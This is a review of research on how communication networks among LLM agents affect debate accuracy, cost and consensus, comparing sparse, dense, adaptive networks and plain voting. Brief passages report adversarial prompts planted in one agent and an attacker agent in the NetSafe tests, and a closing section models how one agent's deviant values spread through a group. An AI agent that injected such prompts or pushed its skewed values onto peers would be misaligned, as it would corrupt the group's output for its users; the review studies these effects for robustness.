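Shen and colleagues tested groups of six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles on questions from MMLU. To measure the spread of errors, they took 500 questions that a group had answered correctly and forced one agent to be wrong. They began with a fully connected network and removed links at random until only a chain was left. The score was highest in the full network and up to 19% lower in the chain. They then took 500 questions that a group had answered wrongly and gave one agent the right answer. The score was lowest in the chain and rose by 10.5% in the full network.

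These percentages don't measure changes in how often the final answer flips, because the maximum score differs between networks. If every forced answer changed the outcome, the score would be 0.45 in the full network, where each of the six agents has five links, and 0.80 in the chain. So the final answer must flip far more often in a full network than in a chain to produce a higher score. This makes the direction of both results more convincing, but their size hard to interpret.

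The 19% and the 10.5% also can't be compared directly. One applies to questions the group got right and the other to questions it got wrong, and in practice the two are rarely equally common. Shen and colleagues also selected the questions separately for each network, so the chain and the full network may not have been tested on the same ones.

### The case for moderate sparsity

Shen and colleagues conclude that a moderately sparse network is best because it blocks many errors but still lets corrections through. In their MMLU experiment, accuracy was highest at intermediate densities. They also compared fixed networks of four to six GPT-4o agents on six benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. A random network had the highest average accuracy at 85.3%, followed by a chain (84.5%), a tree (83.4%) and a complete network (82.2%).

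But in the same comparison, a debate based on the design of Du and colleagues averaged 87.5%, and its agents also read all their peers. The way agents exchange and combine answers evidently mattered at least as much as the number of links. In the complete network of Shen and colleagues, agents write in a fixed order within each round, and each reads only those before it. At the end, a summarising agent produces the final answer.

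Some of the differences are also tiny. On MMLU, the chain beat the complete network by one question out of 153. The gap was much larger on GSM8K, 88.3% against 80.1% on 1,319 problems.

The cost comparison uses 1,000 MMLU questions and GPT-3.5. With five agents, the chain answered 63.3% correctly and cost $4.18, while the complete network answered 61.8% correctly and cost $5.78. With nine agents, the chain answered 65.1% correctly and cost $15.38, while the complete network answered 62.7% correctly and cost $31.67. The chain's saving grew from 28% to 51% because the number of links in a complete network grows much faster than the number of agents. The chain was also faster, taking about 126 minutes with nine agents compared with 236 for the complete network.

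Chains can resist errors, but chains and trees lost up to 11.8% of their performance when Shen and colleagues inserted an adversarial prompt into one agent. Protecting against deliberate attacks may therefore require a different network from protecting against ordinary mistakes.

### EIB-Learner

Shen and colleagues built EIB-Learner (Error-Insight Balanced Learner) to combine both kinds of network. It designs a new network for every question using two graph neural networks, models that update each node's description using its neighbours' descriptions. One runs on a chain and estimates which links would keep errors from spreading. The other runs on a full network and estimates which links would pass on good ideas.

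Each produces a table of link strengths between agents. A third component reads the question and decides how much weight each table gets:

M = a M(dense) + (1 − a) M(sparse)

The software then chooses links at random, with strong ones more likely to be included. The system is trained on 40 or 60 questions and rewarded when the resulting group answers correctly.

EIB-Learner averaged 91.4% on the six benchmarks, compared with 90.0% for G-Designer, an earlier method that also designs a network for each question. On MMLU, it answered three more questions correctly than G-Designer. With nine GPT-3.5 agents, EIB-Learner answered 67.8% of the 1,000 questions correctly and cost $17.02, slightly more than the chain and about half as much as the complete network.

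Removing the dense part lowered accuracy by 3.6 points over three benchmarks, and removing the sparse part lowered it by 1.8. Passing on good answers therefore seems to have mattered more here than stopping bad ones, although Shen and colleagues present moderate sparsity as the main lesson.

### Tests from 2026

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) varied density in a larger group of ten Qwen2.5-7B agents. The agents debated questions from harder versions of GSM8K and MMLU for three rounds, and each read two or four randomly chosen peers, or all nine. Because the peers were chosen at random, the experiment tested the effect of density rather than of a fixed network.

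Reading two peers' answers produced most of the conformity seen with nine. On the mathematics problems, agents adopted the most common answer among their peers 69.4% of the time when they read two and 73.4% when they read nine. On the MMLU questions, the rate rose from 77.2% to 85.5%. At all three densities, debate was no more accurate than letting each agent revise its answer alone.

When agents debated with nine peers, 83.5% of them agreed on the mathematics problems at the end, compared with 73.0% when they revised alone. But accuracy was lower with debate, at 58.8% compared with 61.0%, and debate used more than three times as many tokens.

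*Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. Each agent in a ring reads between 3 and 10 neighbours on each side. A control condition rewires the links at random but keeps each agent's number of peers the same. This separates the effect of the number of peers from that of the distance between agents, since adding links to a ring changes both. As the title states, agents can agree with their neighbours while the group as a whole remains divided. The study has few runs, with three for each combination of model and ring size in one part.

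All of these models are much weaker than the strongest ones now available. Han and colleagues chose older models because a model trained after a claim was fact-checked might have the verdict in its training data. Stronger models could agree more often in the first round, leaving fewer disagreements to resolve through the network, or they could be better at recognizing a correct argument from a single peer.

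### Why the studies disagree

The table compares each sparse network with the fully connected one in the same experiment.

| Study | Agents | Model | Task | Accuracy, sparse vs full | Rounds to consensus, sparse vs full | Tokens or cost, sparse vs full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, ring | 6 | GPT-3.5 | 100 algebra problems | 66.0% vs 64.0% | more in the ring | 41.5% fewer input tokens |
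| Li and colleagues, ring | 6 | GPT-3.5 | 100 word problems | 84.5% vs 84.5% | more in the ring | 43.6% fewer input tokens |
| Li and colleagues, ring | 6 | Mistral 7B | 500 harmlessness labels | 61.7% vs 60.7% | more in the ring | 52.2% fewer input tokens |
| Han and colleagues, ring with pooling | 7 | GPT-4o | 448 factual claims | 79% vs 85% | 5.1 vs 3.4 | 7,600 vs 7,200 tokens |
| Han and colleagues, ring without pooling | 7 | GPT-4o | 448 factual claims | 71% vs 76% | 6.9 vs 5.0 | 9,900 vs 9,800 tokens |
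| Shen and colleagues, chain | 5 | GPT-3.5 | 1,000 MMLU questions | 63.3% vs 61.8% | not reported | $4.18 vs $5.78 |
| Shen and colleagues, chain | 9 | GPT-3.5 | 1,000 MMLU questions | 65.1% vs 62.7% | not reported | $15.38 vs $31.67 |

The disagreement over cost comes from how debates end. A sparse network uses fewer tokens per round, so it saves tokens if every debate has the same number of rounds. If debates stop at consensus, the extra rounds a sparse network needs can cancel the saving. Based on Li and colleagues' figures, a ring of six agents would use fewer tokens on MATH than the full network until it needed about 1.7 times as many rounds.

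The disagreement over accuracy is harder to resolve. Part of it may be noise, since Li and colleagues report gains of one or two questions in a hundred. The debates also differ in form. In a chain, each agent reads one peer's work and adds to it, while agents in a ring keep revising the same answer, so the success of a chain is weak evidence about how well rings perform.

The task probably matters too. Reading more peers should help on claims that a single agent judges correctly 70% of the time, because most peers are usually right, but it should hurt on questions where most agents make the same mistake. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, describes the NetSafe experiment, where one agent in each group was an attacker. Chains resisted the attacker better on factual and common-sense questions, and complete networks did so on mathematics. The factual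 result is the reverse of what Han and colleagues found without an attacker, so the type of question alone does not determine which network is better.

There is also reason to expect small effects in all these experiments. *PACE* (2026) points out that if every agent receives the same prompt, messages between them cannot add information about the answer. The messages can only make the agents think longer about information they already have, which a single agent could also do.

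Links should matter much more when each agent holds a different part of the evidence. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that such groups reached 30.1% accuracy, while a single agent with all the facts reached 80.7%. Li, Han, Shen and their colleagues gave all agents in a group the same question and no private facts, so their results do not show which network would best combine such evidence.

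## Layered, random and adaptive networks compared with simple baselines

After deciding how many peers each agent reads, a designer must still choose which peers it reads and when the exchange ends. Researchers have proposed layered networks, networks trained on sample questions, and networks that change during a debate as the agents' answers change. Most of these designs use less computation than a fully connected debate, but far fewer are clearly better than two simpler options, choosing peers at random and taking a majority vote among agents that never communicate.

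### Layers that pass on finished work

In a layered network, later agents write new answers without changing the earlier ones. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) describes the best-known early example. Several different models answer a question, and each model in the next layer reads all of those answers before writing its own. After a few layers, one model combines the results. This design is meant to keep several candidate answers available until the last step.

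A layered system built only from open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model judges the answers, while GPT-4o alone scored 57.5%. But the layered system called several models many times and GPT-4o answered only once, so the result is weak evidence that the layers themselves improved the score.

Qian, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, extended the idea to any network whose links run one way and form no loops. Their system, MacNet, works through the agents in the order of the links:

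1. An agent at one node produces a piece of work, such as a program.
2. A second agent, assigned to the link, criticises the work and gives instructions for improving it.
3. The agent at the next node revises the work and passes on only the new version, without the conversation behind it.
4. Where several links meet, the agent there merges the versions it receives.

Because agents pass on only the product, their input stays short, which let Qian and colleagues run networks of more than a thousand agents. Irregular networks, with randomly placed links, did better than regular ones such as a full mesh. Qian and colleagues suggest that random links act as shortcuts between distant agents. They also found that quality followed an S-shaped curve as they added agents, but *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that found no universal pattern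 of this kind.

Irregular networks do not always have an advantage either. In *CONCAT*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran five shapes on three models and averaged the results over general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and programming. The table gives accuracy, with the average time in seconds in brackets. Self-consistency samples several answers from one model and takes the most common, so it is a vote without communication. CONCAT is an adaptive design explained below.

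| Design | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered | 64.1% (103) | 84.7% (63) | 87.6% (174) |
| Random | 61.1% (93) | 84.9% (62) | 88.3% (172) |
| Chain | 62.2% (81) | 84.9% (58) | 87.3% (193) |
| Star | 62.0% (105) | 85.2% (68) | 88.0% (212) |
| Fully connected | 62.3% (104) | 84.4% (69) | 86.9% (197) |
| Self-consistency | 62.7% (25) | 85.1% (30) | 87.0% (91) |
| CONCAT | 65.0% (42) | 86.0% (30) | 85.8% (99) |

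Among the five fixed shapes, the layered network ranked first with the smallest model, fourth with the middle one and third with the largest. The random network beat the fully connected one with the two Qwen models but not with Llama. Self-consistency scored within 1.5 points of the best shape in every case and took between a quarter and just over half as long.

### Links chosen by training or by rule

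AgentPrune, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Cut the Crap*, starts with many possible links and gives each one a probability. It adjusts these probabilities based on the group's performance on training questions, then removes the least valuable links to avoid the cost of unhelpful messages. AgentDropout, a related method, also removes agents. In tests by Ma and colleagues, it made the fully connected network 11% to 30% faster, and accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +1.3 points. Both methods need training questions of the same kind as those the group will later answer.

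Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, avoid this training by choosing new links in every round. Their system, DySCo, scores how useful it would be for agent i to read agent j:

sᵢⱼ = αTⱼ + βcⱼ + γDᵢⱼ + δHᵢⱼ − ηLⱼ

Here T is the peer's trust score, c its stated confidence, D the disagreement between the two agents, H how well their roles complement each other, and L the length of the message. The Greek letters are fixed weights, and each agent reads the two peers with the highest scores. With the default weights of 0.30 for trust, 0.20 for confidence and 0.25 for disagreement, an agreeing peer with trust 0.6 and confidence 0.9 scores 0.36 on these three terms. A disagreeing peer scores 0.54, even with trust of only 0.5 and confidence of 0.7. The rule therefore favours objections from fairly reliable agents.

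Each chosen peer sends a critique of at most 120 words instead of its whole answer. The debate ends when the weighted entropy of the answers falls below a threshold, or when the same answer leads for two rounds and confidence has almost stopped rising. The final vote weights every answer by trust and confidence.

Gou and Liu tested six GPT-3.5 agents for up to three rounds on 300 questions from each of three datasets:

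| Method | Grade-school mathematics | Logic | Common sense | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among six separate answers | 78.5% | 72.4% | 80.2% | 2,500 |
| Ring | 80.1% | 74.3% | 82.0% | 4,200 |
| Two random peers | 80.5% | 74.5% | 81.8% | 4,200 |
| Fully connected | 82.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% | 14,500 |
| DySCo | 84.3% | 78.5% | 85.4% | 4,400 |

DySCo groups also agreed sooner than fully connected ones. On the logic questions, one exchange lowered the average answer entropy from 1.54 to 0.62, compared with 0.88 in the fully connected network, and accuracy reached 76.8% instead of 74.5%. A sparse network with well-chosen links can therefore both speed up agreement and improve accuracy.

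How DySCo chooses them so well is less clear. The trust scores depend partly on a verifier that rates each agent's reasoning. For mathematics, this verifier can be a program that checks the answer, but Gou and Liu do not specify which verifier they used in the experiments. If it had access to the correct answers, the comparison was unfair to the ring and the random peers. Without trust weights, DySCo's accuracy on the mathematics questions fell from 84.3% to 81.5%, slightly below the fully connected debate, so its lead depends on those weights. Gou and Liu also warn that an agent that is right by luck or sounds confident can gain influence early and suppress minority arguments.

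### Debates between the leaders of each camp

CONCAT uses the agents' answers to decide who takes part in the debate. After each agent has answered alone, CONCAT groups the agents that gave the same answer and makes the most confident member of each group its leader. Confidence is the average probability the model assigned to the words it wrote. Only leaders exchange messages, so each distinct answer has one representative in the debate. A final call to the model then combines all the agents' answers. If all the agents agree at the start, there is only one leader, with no other leader to exchange messages with.

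The software also removes links between leaders if it expects little benefit from them. When a peer's answer is completely different, the predicted benefit is

b = 4r(1 − r)p − α(1 + 2r) / (2 + 2r + 2p) + α(1 − r)

where r is the reader's confidence, p is the peer's, and α is 0.2. The first part is largest when the reader's confidence is 0.5. If the peer's confidence is 0.9, the predicted benefit is 0.92 for a reader at 0.5 but only 0.08 for a reader at 0.95. A leader that is confidently wrong is therefore among the least likely to read an objection. This saves messages, but it can also protect exactly the errors that make a consensus premature.

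Ma and colleagues based the rule on debates among two to five Llama agents, in which an agent corrected a wrong answer in at most 17% of the pairs they examined. Confident disagreement by a peer predicted these corrections fairly well, with an ROC-AUC of 0.74 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. Some of this accuracy is expected, because a peer with the same wrong answer can seldom correct anyone.

Ma and colleagues measure efficiency as accuracy divided by time, and by this measure CONCAT beat every other multi-agent design they tested. They leave the non-communicating methods out of that comparison. Self-consistency was more efficient than CONCAT with Llama and the larger Qwen model, and almost as efficient with the smaller Qwen model. A single answer from one model was more than three times as efficient as CONCAT with all three models. This is partly due to a flaw in the measure, since halving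 the time raises efficiency as much as doubling the accuracy.

As a control, Ma and colleagues kept the leaders but removed links between them at random. Accuracy with the smaller Qwen model fell only from 86.0% to 85.8%, and the average time fell from 30 to 27 seconds. Removing the grouping of agents had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 84.5% and raising the average time to 47 seconds.

### Switching between a full network and a ring

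*A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas, 2026) changes the density of the whole network. Five agents are fully connected while their disagreement is above a threshold η and form a ring once it is lower. The scheme relies on the averaging model and on the fact that the ring uses fewer resources per round. With the weights in the simulation, each round reduces disagreement to 25% of its previous level in the full network and to at most 72.4% in the ring.

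These two factors are enough to calculate in advance how many rounds the group can need:

K = ⌈ln(η/D) / ln 0.25⌉ + ⌈ln(ε/η) / ln 0.724⌉

D is the starting disagreement, ε is the level that counts as consensus, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With D at 0.30, η at 0.1 and ε at 0.03, the group needs at most one round in the full network and four in the ring. The simulated group took three rounds and used 800 tokens, compared with two rounds and 1,200 tokens for a permanently full network and six rounds and 600 tokens for a permanent ring.

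Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas then had real models plan the software for an emergency medical app, giving each agent a different priority, such as security or cost. Each entry in the table comes from a single run. They scaled the token counts for Gemini and Claude to fit a common budget of 100,000, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Model | Switching | Always full | Always a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
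| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 rounds, 41,700 tokens | 12 rounds, 67,600 tokens | 17 rounds, 60,900 tokens |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 rounds, 92,100 tokens | 9 rounds, 95,000 tokens | 18 rounds, 88,100 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 rounds, 84,900 tokens | no consensus after 9 rounds and 108,200 tokens | 13 rounds, 81,400 tokens |

GPT-5.4 Mini was the only model with which switching was both fastest and used the fewest resources. With Gemini, switching was a compromise between speed and resource use, as the theory predicts. The Claude agents in the full network ran out of budget just before they agreed. The GPT agents' disagreement in the full network rose after rounds 7 and 9, which cannot happen with the simulated agents that average their values.

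The task has no correct answer, so the experiment measures how quickly the agents agree and the resources they use to do so, but not the quality of their agreement. The prompts also told the agents to move towards consensus in every round, and disagreement often grew in tests without that instruction. The scheme links the agents most densely when they disagree most, which is the opposite of what the argument for transient diversity would suggest.

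### Two random peers against planned networks

Wang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the random baseline, using eight agents that each read two peers. The main experiment used GPT-4o mini for up to 14 rounds on five benchmarks: ARC-Challenge and ScienceQA (school science), GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

They also tested a rule that changes the network with the group's uncertainty:

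U = H / (2 log n) + m / (2n)

H is the answer entropy, n is the number of agents, and m is the number of agents that have just changed their answer. For example, U is 0.26 if six of the eight agents give one answer, two give another, and two have just changed their answer. The agents form a ring if U is below 1/3, use small-world links if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and read random peers if it is higher. The learned network is adapted from AgentPrune, trained on separate questions, and restricted to the same two peers per agent.

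| Choice of peers | When the debate ends | Mean accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | round 14 | 76.27% | 57,250 |
| Small-world | round 14 | 77.07% | 57,520 |
| Two random peers | round 14 | 76.87% | 57,380 |
| Guided by uncertainty | round 14 | 76.53% | 57,320 |
| Learned | round 14 | 76.27% | 57,590 |
| Two random peers | round 3 | 77.33% | 12,360 |
| Two random peers | majority stable | 76.13% | 13,820 |
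| Two random peers | majority stable and low uncertainty | 77.20% | 18,600 |
| Guided by uncertainty | majority stable and low uncertainty | 76.80% | 18,840 |

Two other rules switched between networks, one on a preset schedule and one at random, and scored 75.7% and 75.9%. All 11 rules lie within 1.6 points of one another. The paper reports five runs for each result, but most of the means and spreads match three runs of 50 questions per benchmark. If the tests were that size, the small-world network's lead over the ring equals two questions in 250.

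On GPQA Diamond, random peers stopped at round 3 scored 43.3% in one set of debates and 48.7% in another. This gap between runs of the same rule is larger than the differences between the networks, so the experiment cannot rank them. But it gives no reason to train a network or track the agents' uncertainty, since neither improved on random peers.

### When to stop

The saving from stopping early is much larger than any difference between the networks. Random peers used 78% fewer tokens when the debate ended at round 3, after two exchanges, than when it ran to round 14. Accuracy was close to its peak from round 2 to round 5, and later rounds mostly just used more tokens. Wang and colleagues found no reliable difference between round 3 and rounds 2, 4 and 5, so three rounds is a reasonable choice for these tasks but not an optimum.

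The two adaptive rules stop once the majority answer has stayed the same for three consecutive rounds. The stricter rule also requires U to be below 1/3 at both changes of round. Neither rule can stop before round 3, so neither can use fewer tokens than a fixed stop at that round. On the easy ScienceQA questions, the simpler rule stopped at round 3 almost every time. On GPQA Diamond, the stricter rule used about twice as many tokens as the fixed stop (38,300 vs. 19,200), and its accuracy was 44.0% vs. 43.3%, a difference far below the noise.

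Adaptive rules based on stability or entropy do not always spend extra rounds where they help. They measure agreement rather than correctness, and they extend debates on hard questions even when the agents have nothing new to contribute. DySCo's stopping rule has the same limits, but it did save tokens. Without it, the system used 25.4% more tokens on grade-school mathematics and was no more accurate.

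Wang and colleagues repeated the main comparison with other models on ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. The table shows averages across the three benchmarks. In these runs, the round 3 and round 14 results come from the same debates, which makes them easier to compare.

| Model | Ring, round 14 | Random peers, round 14 | Random peers, round 3 | Tokens with random peers, round 14 and round 3 |
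|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 74.0% | 74.4% | 77.1% | 62,900 and 13,500 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.8% | 84.9% | 85.1% | 62,300 and 14,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 82.2% | 40,600 and 11,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.9% | 79.3% | 82.0% | 33,500 and 7,700 |

Accuracy with GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, fell between rounds 3 and 14 on all three benchmarks, including from 58.7% to 54.7% on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4.1 was the exception, rising from 91.3% to 96.0% on grade-school mathematics over the same rounds, so stopping early can reduce accuracy. Neither the ring nor uncertainty-guided links had a reliable advantage over random peers in any of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and random peers had no consistent advantage either. Luna scored lower than GPT-4.1 mini on two of the three benchmarks, so these results may not apply to the strongest current models.

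### What this does to the case for delay

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the ring had no advantage over networks with shorter paths, and ending the debate after two exchanges did no harm in most cases. Li and colleagues suggested that sparse networks do well partly because their agents debate for longer before they agree. If so, the ring should have benefited from its long paths, and stopping early should have made the answers worse.

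Sparse links may instead help by keeping the agents' answers partly independent. In a ring of eight, an agent's answer can depend on only five of the eight initial answers after two revisions. A vote at round 3 therefore combines answers that have influenced each other less than those at round 14. This would explain why a short, sparse debate works well even if agents do not correct more mistakes when they have more time.

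The experiment does not include a fully connected network, so it cannot show whether sparse links are better than dense ones. It also covers only agents without tools, so delaying consensus could still help agents that gather new evidence while they disagree. For ordinary question-answering debates, though, little support remains for the claim that sparse networks improve answers by prolonging debate.

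If independence is what matters, the extreme case is a network with no links, where the agents vote on their first answers. The main comparison by Wang and colleagues does not include such a vote, so it cannot show how much even the first two exchanges contributed.

### A vote without any links

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a vote on five agents' first answers with a fully connected debate, a sparse debate, and a debate in which a central agent combined the others' answers. The seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, word problems, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common-sense question, and harmlessness labels.

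| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Fully connected, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Fully connected, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Sparse, 5 rounds | 71.6% | 67.5% |
| Central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Central agent, 5 rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

The vote had the highest average with both models, but much of its lead came from the arithmetic benchmark, where the Qwen agents scored 99% with a vote and 76% after a two-round, fully connected debate. Without that benchmark, the Qwen averages are almost equal, at 73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for the debate, while with Llama the vote still leads, 69.7% to 67.2%. Longer debates were usually no better. With Qwen2.5 32B, tested on two benchmarks, the vote also matched or slightly beat the best debates.

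### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for an answer, and an agent's chance of giving an answer equals that colour's share of the balls. After reading its peers, the agent adds one ball for every answer it has seen, including its own last one. If the urn holds S balls, a share p of which stand for the correct answer, and the agent reads m answers of which c are correct, its new belief in the correct answer is

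p′ = (Sp + c) / (S + m)

If the agents it reads have the same belief p on average, the expected number of correct answers is mp, and the expected value of p′ is (Sp + mp) / (S + m), which equals p. This makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. In this model, debate can move an agent towards or away from the right answer, but it does not make the agent more likely to be right on average.

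A vote can still help, because it combines several independent answers. Suppose five agents each have three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. Each agent is right 60% of the time, and a majority of five independent agents is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of full communication, each agent is still right 60% of the time, but all five have read the same answers and tend to be wrong together, so the majority is right only 66.7% of the time. In a ring, where agents have fewer answers in common, the majority is right 67.5% of the time. This is one possible reason why sparse debate can beat dense debate while both lose to a plain vote.

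The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This is always true for identical, fully connected agents, because they read the same answers and stay identical. In a ring, beliefs drift apart, and the condition can fail for an individual agent. The expected value of the group's average belief still stays the same, as long as all agents have the same number of links and the same urn size.

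The theorem's most important assumption is that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive to the agents that read them. The agents in the model count answers and ignore arguments, so a convincing proof has no more influence than a guess. They also cannot gather new evidence. The theorem therefore mainly shows that debate works only when right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones, not that debate always fails.

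Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat over the rounds, as the urn model predicts. Hao and colleagues' result for GPT-4o also fits the model, since the exchange changed the majority answer from wrong to right on as many questions as from right to wrong. Neither result shows that the model describes how the agents change their minds, because other processes could produce the same results.

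Voting works only if the correct answer is the one agents are most likely to give. Choi and colleagues also prove that a vote becomes almost certainly correct in very large groups, but the simplest version of their theorem requires more than K/Δ² agents, where K is the number of possible answers and Δ is the correct answer's lead. With four options and a lead of 20 percentage points, the theorem requires more than 100 agents. They give a separate result for small groups.

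### When communication beats a vote

To see how much debate could gain, Choi and colleagues froze each agent's answer as soon as it was correct. The average for fully connected Qwen agents after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, well above the 76.9% for a vote. No real system can do this without knowing the answers, so they also tested two practical rules based on the majority answer. Under one rule, an agent kept its answer whenever it matched the previous majority. Under the other, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. These rules raised the average to 75.2% and 75.8%, respectively, recovering most of the accuracy lost through debate but not beating the vote.

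A reliable external check could partly replace the frozen answers. DySCo's verifier may have done this, since DySCo beat a vote among six agents by 5.2 to 6.1 points. But the ring also beat the vote in the same experiment, by 1.6 to 1.9 points, and it did so in Li and colleagues' tests too. Both studies used GPT-3.5, so Choi and colleagues' conclusion may not hold for every model. With DySCo's token budget, the vote could also have used about ten or eleven separate answers instead of six.

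Differences between agents can help too. When Choi and colleagues gave the agents roles such as doctor and psychologist, a fully connected debate scored 84.2% on medical questions and a vote scored 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. But on word problems, with another set of roles, the vote scored 93.7% and the debate 80.3%.

The case for communication is strongest when agents hold different facts, because a vote cannot combine them. It is also strong when agents must produce a plan or program rather than choose between a few answers. Even then, communication does not always improve results. On a news summarisation task, where no majority vote is possible, Choi and colleagues found little change in quality over three rounds of debate.

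### Teams that use tools

Agents that use tools can obtain new evidence between messages, so the martingale argument does not apply to them directly. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with several kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents in an independent team never communicated. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigned and checked the work, and in a decentralised team, all the agents could read one another's messages. The single agent got as many steps as all the agents in a team combined.

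The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change for each kind of team.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Searching web pages | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

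Teams that communicated did better than independent teams on all four tasks. This does not show that they would beat a vote, because the independent team did not use one. The software joined its members' outputs together without comparing them, which is a much weaker way to use separate attempts.

The effect of a team depended mostly on whether the agents could divide the work. A financial report has parts that several agents can research at once. Crafting a wall in Minecraft means looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the object, in that order. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third job was necessary. The team shared a fixed number of steps, so the unnecessary work left fewer for the task.

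On software repair, all the teams did 2% to 15% worse than the single agent. On command-line tasks, the independent team did 2% better and the centralised one 19% worse. Those two benchmarks had only 20 tasks each, so one task changes a success rate by five percentage points.

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, although the decentralised team's small gain on office tasks is an exception. Their statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in performance but picked the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, so it is more useful for choosing between designs than for predicting their performance. Coordination overhead, which measures the extra computation relative to a single agent, was 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralised ones and 285% for centralised ones.

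They also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' transcripts. Measured by failed tasks, the multi-agent designs amplified errors only about 1.1 to 1.3 times, so independent teams did not fail 17 times as often. Even so, a coordinator that checks the work may well stop some mistakes.

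## How far one agent's value deviation travels

Suppose six agents draft a company's hiring policy together, and one of them puts much more weight on obedience than the others. The communication topology can limit the effect of this deviation by slowing its spread to the other agents, reducing how far their values eventually shift, or keeping it from reaching some of them at all.

These outcomes are easy to confuse in an experiment that stops after a few rounds. If an agent has hardly moved by round 3, the deviation may have died out on the way or may not have arrived yet. The arithmetic in the cases below helps to separate the two. The other agents start at 0, and the deviant agent's value is 1. Except in one-way networks, every agent gives equal weight to its own last value and the last value of each agent it reads, as in the averaging model.

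### An agent that can change its mind

A one-off deviation of 1 by a single agent ends at 1/n for every agent in a group of n. With six agents, that is 0.17 in both the fully connected network and the ring. The fully connected network reaches this value after one round. In the ring, the deviant agent and its two neighbours are at 0.33 after one round, and the other three are still at 0. After three rounds, the deviant agent is at 0.26, its neighbours are at 0.22, the next two are at 0.11, and the agent on the opposite side is at 0.07.

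The average deviation across all six agents is 0.17 in every round in both networks, so the ring never reduces the group's overall deviation, even temporarily. It only keeps the deviation close to its source for longer. Adding agents does reduce the final shift, which is 0.05 with twenty agents.

In a star, the group ends at 0.38 if the hub deviates and at 0.13 if an agent on the rim does. If each of the six agents is equally likely to deviate, the expected result is again 0.17.

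### An agent that never moves

A lone committed agent eventually pulls everyone to 1 in either network. In the fully connected network, each of the other five agents takes a sixth of its new value from the committed agent. The gap between them and the committed agent therefore shrinks to 5/6 of its size every round and halves in about 3.8 rounds. In the ring, the slowest part of the gap shrinks by a factor of

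(1 + 2 cos(π/6)) / 3 = 0.91

per round, so halving takes about 7.4 rounds. The ring slows the spread but does not change the final effect. Groups of language models may be less pliable than this, as Dhayalkar's simulations with committed agents suggest.

Delay still matters if the debate is short. After three revisions, the other five agents average 0.42 in the fully connected network and 0.30 in the ring. But the two agents next to the committed one in the ring are at 0.52, higher than any of the five in the fully connected network. Each of these two reads only one other peer, so the committed agent supplies a third of each neighbor's new value, compared with a sixth in the fully connected network.

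With sparse links, fewer agents read the deviant agent directly, but it has more influence on those that do, because they have fewer other values to weigh against its value.

### Agents that hold on to part of their first view

The averaging model assumes that agents forget where they started. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen changed this in 1990 by adding a constant pull towards each agent's initial view:

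xᵢ(t+1) = γ xᵢ(0) + (1 − γ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

The weight γ measures the agent's stubbornness. At γ = 0 the formula is plain averaging, and at γ = 1 the agent is committed.

Suppose that one agent is committed and the other five give 20% of the weight to their initial view. In the fully connected network, they settle at the value x that solves

x = 0.8 × (5x + 1) / 6

which is 0.40. In the ring, the two neighbours of the committed agent settle at 0.44, the next two at 0.22 and the opposite one at 0.16, for an average of 0.30. Now the ring does reduce the final effect, because every agent along the path pulls the value back towards its own starting point. The neighbours, however, still end up slightly worse off than they would be in the full network.

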